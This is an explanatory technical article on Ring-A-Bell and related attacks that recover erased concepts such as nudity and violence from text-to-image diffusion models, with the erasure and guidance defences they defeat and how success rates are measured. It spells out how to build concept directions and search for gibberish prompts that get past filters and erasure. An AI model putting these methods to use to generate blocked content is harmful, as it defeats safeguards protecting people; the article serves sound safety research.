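# Model-agnostic concept-vector attacks on text-to-image models: Ring-A-Bell and why its prompts transfer

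## How a prompt steers an image generator, and where a concept can be blocked

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Much of the safety research on such models uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, study and change. Text-to-image models learn from huge collections of images scraped from the web, and some of what they learn is unwelcome, such as nudity, gore and the styles of living artists. Developers have responded with filters and with concept erasure, which means changing a generator or its sampling procedure so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept.

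Other researchers then check whether the concept is gone, usually by working on the erased generator itself. In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) instead prepared their attack prompts using only an openly available text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers. The prompts still worked on several generators in which other teams had blocked the concept in quite different ways, by erasure or guidance. The way a prompt steers an image generator may explain why.

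### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and an image autoencoder (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand the latent back into pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this arrangement in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because running the whole process on raw pixels took so much computation.

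Given the prompt "a red car beside a lake", software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text encoder then converts the tokens into an embedding, which here is a sequence of vectors, one for each token position. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use a pretrained encoder from the CLIP family, which learned from pairs of images and captions. This encoder has about 123 million parameters, compared with 860 million for the denoiser, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). It accepts at most 77 tokens. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) notes that some other generators, such as Imagen and PixArt, avoid that limit by using T5, an encoder trained only on text.

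The denoiser, which makes the picture, is trained to predict the random noise mixed into latents. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to predict the noise, subtracts a little of that prediction, and repeats the last two steps about 50 times. The decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

The embedding enters at each of these steps through a mechanism called cross-attention. At several layers, the denoiser computes a query vector for each region of the half-finished image, and a key and a value vector for each token of the prompt. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, slightly simplified:

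output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = W_Q · (image features), K = W_K · (embedding), V = W_V · (embedding)

The W matrices are learned weights and d is the dimension of the vectors. The softmax function turns the matches between queries and keys into shares that add up to one. A region whose query matches the key for "car" receives a large share of the value for "car".

The denoiser stores what a car looks like in self-attention as well as cross-attention. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar car images, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention, in which regions of the image exchange information, helped form the car in both cases. So a model can lose the link from a word to an object and still be able to draw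 the object.

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes the generator as a composition, M = G ∘ τ, where τ is the text encoder and G is everything after it. G receives the prompt's embedding rather than its words, so two prompts with the same embedding give the same distribution of images, even if their wording differs. A gibberish string whose embedding is close to that of "a red car" may well produce a red car.

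### Guidance

Left to itself, the denoiser follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They randomly drop the conditioning information (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. At generation time the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

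ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the current noisy latent, c is the embedding of the prompt, ε(z, c) is the prediction with the prompt, and ε(z) is the prediction without it. The guidance scale s sets how strongly the prompt steers the prediction. At s = 1 the formula reduces to ε(z, c), and a common setting is 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w)ε(z, c) − wε(z), so their w is s − 1.

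The bracketed term is what the prompt adds to the picture at that step. Several concept-removal methods put the unwanted concept into the same kind of term and reverse its sign.

### Six places to block a concept

The most obvious way to keep a concept out of a generator is to keep it out of the training images. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0, using 150,000 GPU-hours. When Gandikota and colleagues tested it on a standard set of 4,703 prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Because retraining takes so much computation and only partly removes the concept, most researchers prefer to intervene in a finished model, which they can do at any point between the prompt and the final image.

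A filter can block a concept at the prompt by rejecting or rewriting the request before the generator runs, without changing the generator. The simplest filter is a list of banned words. Kim and Qi describe two filters that use language models. ORES rewrites a risky prompt into a safe one, and GuardT2I tries to recognise and refuse adversarial prompts.

**The text encoder.** According to Kim and Qi, Safe-CLIP fine-tunes CLIP on matched sets of safe and unsafe texts and images, so that the encoder represents an unsafe prompt much like a safe one. AdvUnlearn, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternates between searching for prompts that bring the concept back and updating the encoder to resist them. Adding adversarial training to an existing erasure method at first made ordinary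 images noticeably worse, so they also required the model's output to stay close to the original on a set of harmless prompts. Both methods leave the denoiser unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues could use their encoder in other diffusion models. TEA, by Farashah and colleagues, also changes only the encoder. It trains on pairs of prompts that are alike in meaning except that one contains the concept, until a second network can no longer tell which one does.

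**The embedding.** SAFREE inspects each prompt's embedding, uses a projection to suppress the part associated with the unwanted concept, and passes the altered embedding to the denoiser. It changes none of the model's weights.

**The denoiser's weights.** This is the most crowded category. Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, by Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoiser and leaves the text encoder untouched. Given the concept c, the edited denoiser learns to output what the original would have predicted under guidance in the opposite direction:

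ε(z) − k · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

where k sets the strength of the erasure. The method has two variants. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, and suits an artist's style that should vanish when a prompt names the artist. ESD-u tunes the other layers, and suits a concept such as nudity that should disappear whether or not the prompt mentions it.

Concept Ablation also fine-tunes cross-attention, but it trains the denoiser to treat the unwanted concept as it treats a broader "anchor" prompt. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) gives Concept Ablation only 100 training steps per concept in its comparison of erasure methods. Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the same layers to reduce the image's attention to the concept's tokens. Neither method alters the text encoder.

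Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, needs no training loop. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the matrices W_K and W_V, which turn the embedding into keys and values. For every embedding cᵢ in the set E of concepts to erase they choose a replacement cᵢ*, and for every embedding cⱼ in a set P they ask for no change. The new matrix W minimises

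Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which takes under a minute to compute. For example, the solution can make the embedding of an artist's name produce the keys and values that "art" originally produced. The constraint covers only the listed embeddings, so the effect on an embedding that is on neither list is an unplanned result of the algebra.

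**The guidance.** A negative prompt is the simplest intervention during sampling. The software replaces ε(z), the prediction without a prompt, with a prediction for the unwanted concept, so that guidance pushes away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keeps ε(z) and subtracts a safety term:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ], with γ = μ · [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

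where u is the embedding of a text that describes unwanted content. The factor μ works number by number, and is zero wherever the prompt is not pulling the image towards u. SLD can also wait for a few steps before it starts, so that the composition of the picture survives. Its four settings run from "weak" to "max", and at "max" it behaves much like a negative prompt. All the weights, in the encoder and the denoiser alike, stay as they were.

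A concept can be blocked in the finished image. Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker, a classifier that examines the output and returns a black image if it finds something forbidden. The checker doesn't affect how the image is generated.

Some of these interventions are much easier for a user to undo than others. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion at home can delete the safety checker or switch off SLD, which is Gandikota and colleagues' main argument for changing the weights instead. Users of a hosted service can't do either, so the argument is much weaker there.

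Changing the weights does not guarantee a clean removal either, even without an attack. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one everyday object erased, and tested whether an image classifier could still recognise the object in their output. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for "French horn", but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for "church", because the model stopped drawing crosses but still drew churches. Average accuracy for objects that were not meant to be erased also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Upman et al. (2026) point out in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that methods that act during sampling can also be too coarse to separate a concept from visually similar ones.

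### Three kinds of attacker

How alarming a successful attack is depends on what the attacker had to work with.

A white-box attacker has the erased model's weights. The attacker can compare the model's noise predictions for a candidate prompt with those that would produce the forbidden concept, then adjust the prompt to reduce the difference. The white-box attack P4D takes its target predictions from an unerased copy of the generator, so it needs two models. According to Zhang and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the erased model. These attacks are good stress tests, but few users of a commercial service could run one.

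A query attacker can only use the generator as a customer would, by sending a prompt, looking at the image or the refusal, and trying again. The feedback is slow and crude, but it comes from the real target with all its filters in place.

In a model-agnostic attack such as Ring-A-Bell, the attacker has only a text encoder and gets no feedback from the target model. The attacker prepares the prompts offline, then uses the same ones on every model. Success is stronger evidence against a defence than success with access to the model's weights, because the attacker could not tailor the prompts to that defence. Failure is less informative, because the concept may be gone or the prompt may have been a poor fit for that model.

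Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Hsu and colleagues call their setting "black-box access", which most readers would take to include queries. Kim and Qi divide attacks only by whether they need the denoiser, which puts the query attacker and the encoder-only attacker in the same group. Farashah and colleagues run Ring-A-Bell both as a fixed list of prompts and in a white-box variant, so the attack's name alone is not enough to identify which attacker a figure describes.

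### What the success rates measure

Most of these experiments start from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), the set of 4,703 prompts mentioned above. Schramowski and colleagues built it by searching a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images with 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and keeping the user-written prompts behind the top results. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of the prompts, yet 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them counted as inappropriate. The gap suggests that a filter on wording alone would miss a great deal, although a toxicity score is not the same as a list of banned words.

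There are too many images to check by hand, so researchers use detectors to classify them. NudeNet finds exposed body parts and gives each a label and a confidence score. Q16 classifies whether an image is inappropriate in a much broader sense, and researchers use it to detect violence and blood. Experimenters use these detectors to measure results, whereas the safety checker is part of the system being tested.

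The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts whose images the detector classifies as containing the concept. Kim and Qi define nearly the same quantity, the share of images in which a classifier still detects the erased concept, but call it the "erasure success rate". That name is easy to misread, because a low rate means the erasure succeeded.

An ASR looks like a property of a model, but it depends heavily on choices that each team makes for itself:

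| Work | What counts as a hit | How the team counts |
|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | Exposed genitalia (NudeNet), or anything Q16 flags | Ten images per prompt |
| Gandikota and colleagues (ESD) | Exposed body parts of any kind (NudeNet) | One image per prompt, reported as a total |
| Hsu and colleagues | Any of four NudeNet labels; for violence, Q16 | One image per prompt; a "union" score counts a prompt if any of three attack settings works |
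| Farashah and colleagues | NudeNet confidence above 0.6, or above 0.45 for one benchmark | Share of attack prompts |

Even without an attack, the reported rate of inappropriate images depends on what is counted. Schramowski and colleagues counted seven kinds of inappropriate content and reported 39%. Gandikota and colleagues used the same generator and prompts but counted only nudity, and reported 796 images, or 17% of 4,703.

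Smaller differences in method also affect the scores. Lowering the confidence threshold can only add hits. Farashah and colleagues use a threshold of 0.45 for one set of attack prompts and 0.6 for the others, so the columns of a single table are not on the same scale. They took the lower value from earlier work, presumably to stay comparable with it. A union score is always at least as high as the score of any one of its settings. A team with a longer list of labels may count a picture as a success when another team would not. A team that keeps only the I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity also starts from a higher baseline than one that uses them all.

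The detectors also make mistakes, and they make more on some kinds of image than on others. Schramowski and colleagues found that Q16 flags many harmless pictures. They put the false-positive rate of their combined detector at roughly 9%, the overall level SLD reached on its strongest setting, so even a model that produced no unsafe images would not score zero on that measure. Hsu and colleagues suspect that Q16 picks up blood more readily than firearms or robbery. Gandikota and colleagues found NudeNet unreliable for one class of body part and had to check those images by eye. Any of these errors could produce a gap of a few points between two papers. A comparison within one paper is much safer if it uses the same detector, threshold and prompts for every model.

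## How Ring-A-Bell finds a concept direction and a prompt that carries it

Ring-A-Bell had a close predecessor with the opposite aim. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) tried to remove things from a picture by adding five characters to the prompt. Their attack used only the CLIP text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it needed no queries to the generator, while an earlier attack had needed 10,000 for each prompt.

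Their basic version looks for the five characters that turn the prompt's embedding furthest from where it was:

minimise cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

where τ is the text encoder, x is the original prompt and x′ is the prompt with the extra characters. Cosine similarity, written cos, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This version changes the picture, but the attacker has no say in how.

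To remove one chosen thing, such as the young man from "A snake and a young man", Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten simple scenes that ended in "and a young man". They then deleted that phrase from each scene and subtracted the embeddings:

dᵢ = τ(sᵢ) − τ(sᵢ′)

Here sᵢ is a scene with the young man and sᵢ′ is the same scene without him. They then kept each dimension j of the embedding only if |Σᵢ sign(dᵢⱼ)| > 0.9 × 10. A nine-to-one split gives a total of only 8, so all ten differences had to agree in sign. They called these dimensions "steerable key dimensions" and reran the search with cosine similarity computed on them alone.

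The vote identifies which dimensions of the embedding represent the young man, but discards the sign and size of the change. This is enough to remove him, since almost any change from the original values will work. But the formula doesn't constrain the other dimensions, so the snake survives only if the five characters happen not to affect it.

The measure of success was the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. For attacks meant to remove an object, the text named that object, so a lower score was better. Over 20 prompts with ten images each, the average was 0.229 with no attack and 0.223 with five random characters. A greedy search lowered it to 0.204, a gradient method to 0.189 and a genetic algorithm to 0.186. The largest of these drops is about one standard deviation, and a CLIP score can't be converted into the share of images that still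 contained the object. The untargeted attack, scored against the whole prompt, lowered the score from 0.277 to 0.203.

The characters in a suffix can suggest a misleading explanation for its effect. In one case, a suffix added to "A black bicycle against a brick wall" produced pictures of a robot, and Zhuang and colleagues wondered whether "wall" followed by an "E" had called up the film *WALL-E*. The suffix had lowered the CLIP score from 0.293 to 0.217. Adding a plain "E" left it at 0.297, adding "WALLE" at 0.291, and changing "wall" to "wall-E" at 0.285, so the film reference accounted for almost none of the effect.

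### The white-box objective behind Ring-A-Bell

Ring-A-Bell presents a way to make text-to-image models generate a concept they have been altered to block. The paper first describes how an attacker with full access to the model would do this.

Let ε_θ be the original denoiser and ε_θ′ the erased one. Given the concept c, the original model reaches its image through a sequence of latents, from pure noise z_T down to the finished z₀. The attacker looks for some other input c̃ that makes the erased model about equally likely to follow the same path:

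P_θ(z₀, …, z_T | c) ≈ P_θ′(z₀, …, z_T | c̃)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero if they are identical. Minimising it here looks hopeless at first, because the distributions cover whole sequences of latents. But generation is a chain in which each latent depends only on the one before it. The probability of a path is therefore a product of one term per step, and the logarithm in the KL divergence turns that product into a sum. Both models start from the same kind of random noise, so that part cancels. Each remaining term compares two normal distributions with the same fixed variance, and the KL divergence between those is just the squared difference of their means, up to a constant. The means depend on the predicted noise, which leaves

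L_white = Σₜ E ‖ρ · [ε_θ(zₜ, c, t) − ε_θ′(zₜ, c̃, t)]‖²

where ρ is a weight and E is an average over latents that the original model produces for c. In words, the attacker should find an input that makes the erased model predict the noise that the original would have predicted for the forbidden concept. P4D does the same thing at one randomly chosen step instead of summing over all of them, so Hsu and colleagues count it as a special case.

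Ring-A-Bell gives four reasons for not relying on this loss. The attacker needs the erased model's weights and also an unerased model. The loss is an average over random latents, so a decent estimate may take many samples. The two denoisers must also be similar enough in design for their noise predictions to be compared element by element. These problems mostly affect outsiders. A developer who has just erased a concept from Stable Diffusion has both models, so the white-box attack is probably the better test for them.

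### Three steps that need only a text encoder

**Averaging the pairs.** The model-agnostic version replaces the unknown c̃ with something the attacker can compute from prompt pairs, which are pairs of prompts alike in meaning except that one contains the concept. With N pairs and a text encoder f, the concept direction is

ĉ = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(Pᵢ with the concept) − f(Pᵢ without it)]

Hsu and colleagues had ChatGPT write sentences containing the concept and then remove it by changing as few words as possible. For an artist's style, they had it list landscapes and paired each one with a copy that added "with Van Gogh style". They used 50 pairs for nudity and 30 for violence. Their encoder was CLIP ViT-L/14.

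The difference between a single pair of prompts mixes the concept with unrelated content. Subtracting the embedding of "a bench by a lake" from that of "a car parked by a lake" leaves some car, some negative bench and a little parking. If later pairs contrast the car with a tree and then a boat, averaging the differences tends to shrink the bench, tree and boat components while the car remains. When errors are independent from pair to pair, averaging 50 pairs cuts the typical error to about a seventh of that from one pair.

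But averaging can't remove anything the pairs have in common. If ChatGPT puts every car on a road, ĉ will contain road. Hsu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that their average is free of the influence of context and captures the concept's "full semantics".

Later work on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a network's internal activity to change its output, uses much more closely matched pairs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds each text pair by filling a template with one of 100 subjects and changing only the last word, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". This leaves little room for unrelated differences between the prompts. A drawback is that the resulting vector points away from sad as much as towards happy. The same is true of any Ring-A-Bell pair that swaps a word for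 its opposite, but not of the Van Gogh pairs, where the second prompt merely lacks the style.

**Adding the direction to a prompt.** The attacker takes a starting prompt P and moves its embedding along ĉ:

P̃ = f(P) + η · ĉ

The strength coefficient η sets how far the embedding moves along the concept direction. At η = 1, it moves by the average gap between the two sides of a pair. Hsu and colleagues usually used much larger values, such as 3.5 for cars and up to 5.5 for violence, though they used only 0.9 for Van Gogh's style. At 3.5, the goal embedding is more car-like than that of an ordinary sentence about a car, and probably no sentence has that embedding.

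These values of η are hard to compare because the length of ĉ can vary too. The more the differences between paired prompts vary in direction, the more they cancel when averaged, so ĉ is shorter and needs a larger η to have the same effect. The violence pairs ranged from blood to firearms and robbery, which may be one reason for the large η there, although the prompts and the defences differed too.

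**Searching for a prompt.** P̃ is a set of numbers, and a user can only type text. So the last step looks for a string of K tokens whose embedding is as near to P̃ as possible:

minimise ‖f(P̂) − P̃‖² over all P̂ in S^K

where S is the encoder's vocabulary. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so there are about 10⁷⁵ strings of length 16, and nobody can try them all.

The attacker also can't search for the prompt by computing a slope and repeatedly taking a small step downhill, as one can with continuous quantities. Each position holds one whole token, so the attacker can replace "lake" with "road" but can't add one per cent of "road" to it. Moving to the next number in the vocabulary isn't a small step either, because tokens with neighbouring numbers may be unrelated.

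A genetic algorithm avoids the difficulty because it doesn't need a slope. It starts with a population of random candidates and scores each by its squared distance from P̃. The closer candidates become parents. New candidates combine tokens from two parents (crossover) or have some tokens replaced at random (mutation), and the cycle repeats. Ring-A-Bell started with 200 random prompts and ran 3,000 generations. If the population stayed at 200, that makes 600,000 scorings, each of which requires running the text encoder but not generating an image.

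The genetic algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best prompt, and it tries only 600,000 of 10⁷⁵ possibilities. It works as well as it does because a useful fragment from one candidate can pass to the next generation and combine with a useful fragment from another. This is not fully reliable for text, because the encoder's representation of each token depends on the tokens before it, so a fragment that helped in one string may do nothing in another. Some search methods can still use gradients. Hsu and colleagues tried one, called PeZ, and found it competitive with the genetic algorithm overall but less effective on violence.

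The objective doesn't reward grammar or readability, so the prompt the search finds, P̂, usually looks like gibberish. It needn't keep the starting prompt's words either, because the search uses P only through its embedding. The generator receives f(P̂) rather than P̃, and the two differ by whatever distance the search failed to close. An attack may therefore fail because of a poor ĉ, a badly chosen η or an unlucky search, and it's impossible to tell which from the image alone.

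### A car in three dimensions

Real embeddings have far too many dimensions to follow by hand, but the arithmetic is the same with three. Suppose the first dimension mostly tracks cars. (Real dimensions rarely have such tidy meanings.) Two prompt pairs about cars give the differences

(0.8, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0)

The second pair also moved the embedding slightly in another dimension, perhaps because it added a road along with the car. The average is ĉ = (0.7, 0.1, 0).

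The starting prompt, a lakeside scene without a car, has the embedding f(P) = (0.1, 0.5, 0.3). With η = 2 the goal is

(0.1, 0.5, 0.3) + 2 × (0.7, 0.1, 0) = (1.5, 0.7, 0.3)

The search has turned up two candidate prompts:

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from the goal | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 |
| B | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (1.3, 0.2, 0) | 1.69 + 0.04 = 1.73 |

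A is clearly the better match. It has most of the added car component and keeps the 0.3 in the third dimension, which represents the lakeside. B is almost the same as the starting prompt.

Which prompt matches the goal better depends on η. At η = 0 the goal is the starting prompt, and B is the better match, at 0.01 against 1.22 for A. The two match equally well at an η of about 0.85, and above that A matches better. If η is too small, the search may therefore find the best match and still return a prompt with no car in it.

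In this example, the sign vote used by Ring-A-Bell's predecessor would keep the first dimension, where both differences are positive, and drop the second, where one is zero. The attacker would know that a car increases the first dimension, but not that it does so by about 0.7. Ring-A-Bell keeps the 0.7, but it also keeps the 0.1 that comes from the road.

Hsu and colleagues ran the real attack against the official ESD model with cars erased. Their sample images show cars, but they report no success rate for this concept.

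### One vector or seventy-seven

The toy example treats an embedding as a single list of numbers. Hsu and colleagues don't state the shape of f(P), which could stand for either of two outputs of CLIP's text encoder.

CLIP's text encoder represents a prompt in two ways. The first is the array that Stable Diffusion's denoiser takes as input, with a row of 768 numbers for each of 77 token positions. The second is a single "pooled" vector of 768 numbers. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes how CLIP computes this vector by applying a linear projection to the array's row at the end-of-text token. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that CLIP learns mainly through the end-of-text position. The other rows get their content only indirectly, yet Stable Diffusion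 uses them all.

f(P) is more likely to be the full array than the pooled vector. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) restates the Ring-A-Bell formula, calls ĉ an "empirical concept direction" and gives the size of CLIP's embedding as 77 by 768. If f(P) were the pooled vector, ĉ would be a direction in the everyday sense, but matching the pooled vector would not determine the other 76 rows of the array, so two prompts could agree on it and still give the denoiser rather different inputs.

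An array can still have a direction, because its rows can be joined end to end into one long vector, as *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) does. For CLIP, this vector has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. Subtraction, averaging and squared distance work on it as they did in three dimensions. But each part of ĉ now belongs to a position, so the fifth row of ĉ is added to the fifth row of the new prompt, whether that row holds "lake" or "the".

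Each row of CLIP's text embedding depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. In a Van Gogh pair, the rows for the landscape are therefore identical in both prompts, and their difference is exactly zero. The embeddings differ only from the row where the added phrase begins. Because the landscape descriptions vary in length, that row changes from pair to pair, and averaging spreads the phrase's effect over several rows.

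The smearing probably does less harm than one would expect, because CLIP pads a short prompt to 77 positions with copies of the end-of-text token. These copies come after all the words, so each can encode the meaning of the whole prompt. *STEDiff* (2026) found that the row for even one of them was enough to generate an image similar to the original. Every pair therefore contributes its concept to the late rows of ĉ, wherever the concept appeared in the sentence.

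By contrast, *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that blocking the rows of the actual words changed the picture a great deal, while blocking the same number of padding rows had a negligible effect. The two findings are compatible because the padding contains enough information to make the picture, but the denoiser relies mostly on the words when it has both. This makes the squared distance a somewhat crude target for Ring-A-Bell. It weights all 77 rows equally, so with a ten-word prompt most of its terms come from padding rows, which the denoiser uses less.

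*Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) also averages differences over contrasting prompts, but more carefully. It takes each difference only at the subject's row, such as the row for "person" in prompts that differ in the person's age. It then adds the average to the subject's row in a new prompt, wherever that row is. This is a direction in a much cleaner sense, because it describes a change to a person rather than to a fixed position in the prompt.

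*DOS* (2025) tested the two kinds of embedding separately. Adding the difference between "chocolate" and "bread" to the row for "pretzel" gave a chocolate-coated pretzel. Adding the difference between "Arctic" and "desert" to the end-of-text row and the pooled vector moved a camel from sand to snow without changing the camel. These are single examples, so they give little evidence of how often the method works, but they make it plausible that ĉ carries its concept under either reading of f(P).

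### Antonyms and a prefix

Later attacks kept the idea of adding and subtracting concepts but changed other parts of the method. One criticism of Ring-A-Bell was that the finished prompt could lose the rest of the scene. *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* (JPA; Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original prompt and puts a few new tokens in front of it.

JPA builds its direction from pairs of single-word antonyms supplied by ChatGPT. It averages the differences between their embeddings, as Ring-A-Bell does with sentences, and adds the average to the prompt's embedding, with a coefficient λ in place of η. Word pairs are easier to produce than sentence pairs and bring in less unrelated content. However, they suit qualities such as "old" better than objects such as "car", which have no opposite.

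The search then maximises cosine similarity to the goal instead of minimising squared distance, which can change the candidate it picks. In the toy example, the goal was (1.5, 0.7, 0.3). A candidate at (0.75, 0.35, 0.15) points in the same direction at half the length. Its cosine similarity is 1, compared with 0.999 for A, but its squared distance is 0.71, compared with 0.10 for A.

Some evidence supports comparing embeddings by direction. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) looked up tokens' nearest neighbours under both measures. Cosine similarity found tokens with related meanings, whereas Euclidean distance also returned unrelated tokens whose embeddings had a similar length. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared the vectors that go into the encoder and JPA compares those that come out. The switch may also matter little, since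 the two measures rank candidates identically if all their embeddings have the same length.

JPA also drops the genetic algorithm. During the search, each position in the prefix holds a weighted blend of every token in the vocabulary. The weights are continuous, so Ma and colleagues can follow a gradient, and at the end they keep the token with the largest weight at each position. They report a much faster search than earlier methods, but the last step introduces a rounding error because the search optimized the full blend rather than the single token that replaces it.

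CLIP processes text from left to right, so placing the new tokens in front can change the embedding of every word that follows. It also shifts those words by one position per new token. If JPA compares full arrays, the words no longer line up with their own rows in the goal, and comparing pooled vectors would make more sense.

### A reference image

*Antelope* (Zhao, Chen and Gao, 2024) adds new tokens at the end of the prompt, where they can't affect the rows of the words before them. Its direction is also cruder than Ring-A-Bell's because it isn't averaged over pairs. Antelope subtracts one token's embedding from the prompt's embedding and adds another's, so any oddity of those two tokens becomes part of the target embedding.

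Antelope also gives the search a picture to aim at, as two earlier attacks, MMP-Attack and RT-Attack, had done. The attacker first generates images with an unprotected model and chooses one as a reference. CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption land near each other, and the search can therefore compare a candidate prompt with the reference directly:

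L = γ · [1 − cos(candidate, text goal)] + (1 − γ) · [1 − cos(candidate, reference image)]

Zhao and colleagues set γ = 0.2, which gives the image term of Antelope's loss four times the weight of the text term. Because the embedding arithmetic counts for less at that setting, a success for Antelope is weak evidence about concept directions. CLIP produces one vector per image for comparison with text, so the image term has to use the pooled text vector.

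A reference image should help keep the composition, which a text goal leaves vague, but using one requires more components. Ring-A-Bell needs only a text encoder, while Antelope needs CLIP's image encoder and a working generator, which it uses to check candidate prompts by making images from them before accepting one. Zhao and colleagues then transfer the finished prompts to hosted services whose weights they can't see.

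### Arithmetic inside the denoiser

Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, add and subtract at a later stage, using guidance terms rather than embeddings. A prompt c contributes the guidance term g(c) = s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]. Some software lets a user combine several prompts in one picture by adding their guidance terms and subtracting those for anything unwanted. The attack consists of choosing these terms well.

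Their running example is a model that has had zebras erased. The prompt "zebra standing in the field" no longer works by itself, so they compute

ε(z) + g("zebra standing in the field") + g("a cake in the shape of zebra") − g("a cake")

The cake cancels and, if all goes well, the zebra is left over.

The argument assumes that guidance in the original model is roughly additive, so the guidance for a zebra-shaped cake is close to the guidance for a zebra plus the guidance for a cake. Petsiuk and Saenko say that this holds at some points in the space, not everywhere. They also assume that erasure is local. They model the erased guidance as a mixture of the original guidance and whatever the developers substituted for it, where the substitute's share is 1 at "zebra" and decays exponentially with distance. Far from "zebra", the erased model behaves like the original, so subtracting its guidance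 for a cake from its guidance for a zebra-shaped cake gives a result close to the original guidance for a zebra.

They prove this in the limit, as the distance between the detour concept and the erased one goes to infinity, but the distance between a cake and a zebra is finite. The combined prompt also has to be far enough from the erased concept to escape the erasure and still close enough to mean zebra, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. They therefore chose "a cake in the shape of a zebra" over "a cake and a zebra", since the shaped cake stays nearer to plain cake.

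According to Petsiuk and Saenko, this approach tests a different weakness than Ring-A-Bell does. They say that attacks which search for prompts exploit gaps close to the erased concept, where the erasure failed to generalise, while their own inputs lie further away, in regions the developers meant to leave intact. A defence trained to resist odd strings near "zebra" would therefore not stop the cake example.

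They also consider their attack more practical because it needs no search and no model weights, whereas Ring-A-Bell needs the internals of a text encoder. For most targets, though, Ring-A-Bell seems more practical. Anyone can download CLIP and prepare Ring-A-Bell prompts before choosing a target. Guidance arithmetic happens while the target is generating the image, so the target must accept several prompts with positive and negative weights. Some services have offered this, and anyone with the model's code can add it, but the attack can't run on a service with a single text box.

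## The argument from structure: why the direction should transfer, and when it should not

Hsu and colleagues argue that Ring-A-Bell succeeds because safety mechanisms either teach a model to dissociate certain words from a concept or filter those words out, which leaves less obvious links between text and concept in place. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a single prompt works on several models whose developers blocked the concept in different ways. Most of these models use exactly the same text encoder, which better explains the transfer.

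### One embedding in many generators

In the composition M = G ∘ τ, G is everything after the text encoder τ, including the sampling procedure. Farashah and colleagues define a function that gives, for each embedding z, the probability that G turns it into a picture of the concept:

h(z) = E[φ(G(z))]

Here φ is 1 if the picture contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the average is over the random noise that generation starts from. If the concept is cars, h is close to 1 at the embedding of "a red car beside a lake" and close to 0 at the embedding of "a lake".

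Suppose a developer erases cars by changing G to G′. This replaces h with a new function h′ but leaves τ alone. A prompt that the attacker found with a downloaded copy of the encoder therefore has the same embedding z in the erased model and in every other model whose developers changed only G. The chance of success on each model is that model's h′(z), so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about G′ as long as h′ has stayed high near z.

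The developer has checked h′ at the embeddings of "car" and some related prompts. Low values there don't guarantee a low value at z, which may be the embedding of a string that nobody would think to test.

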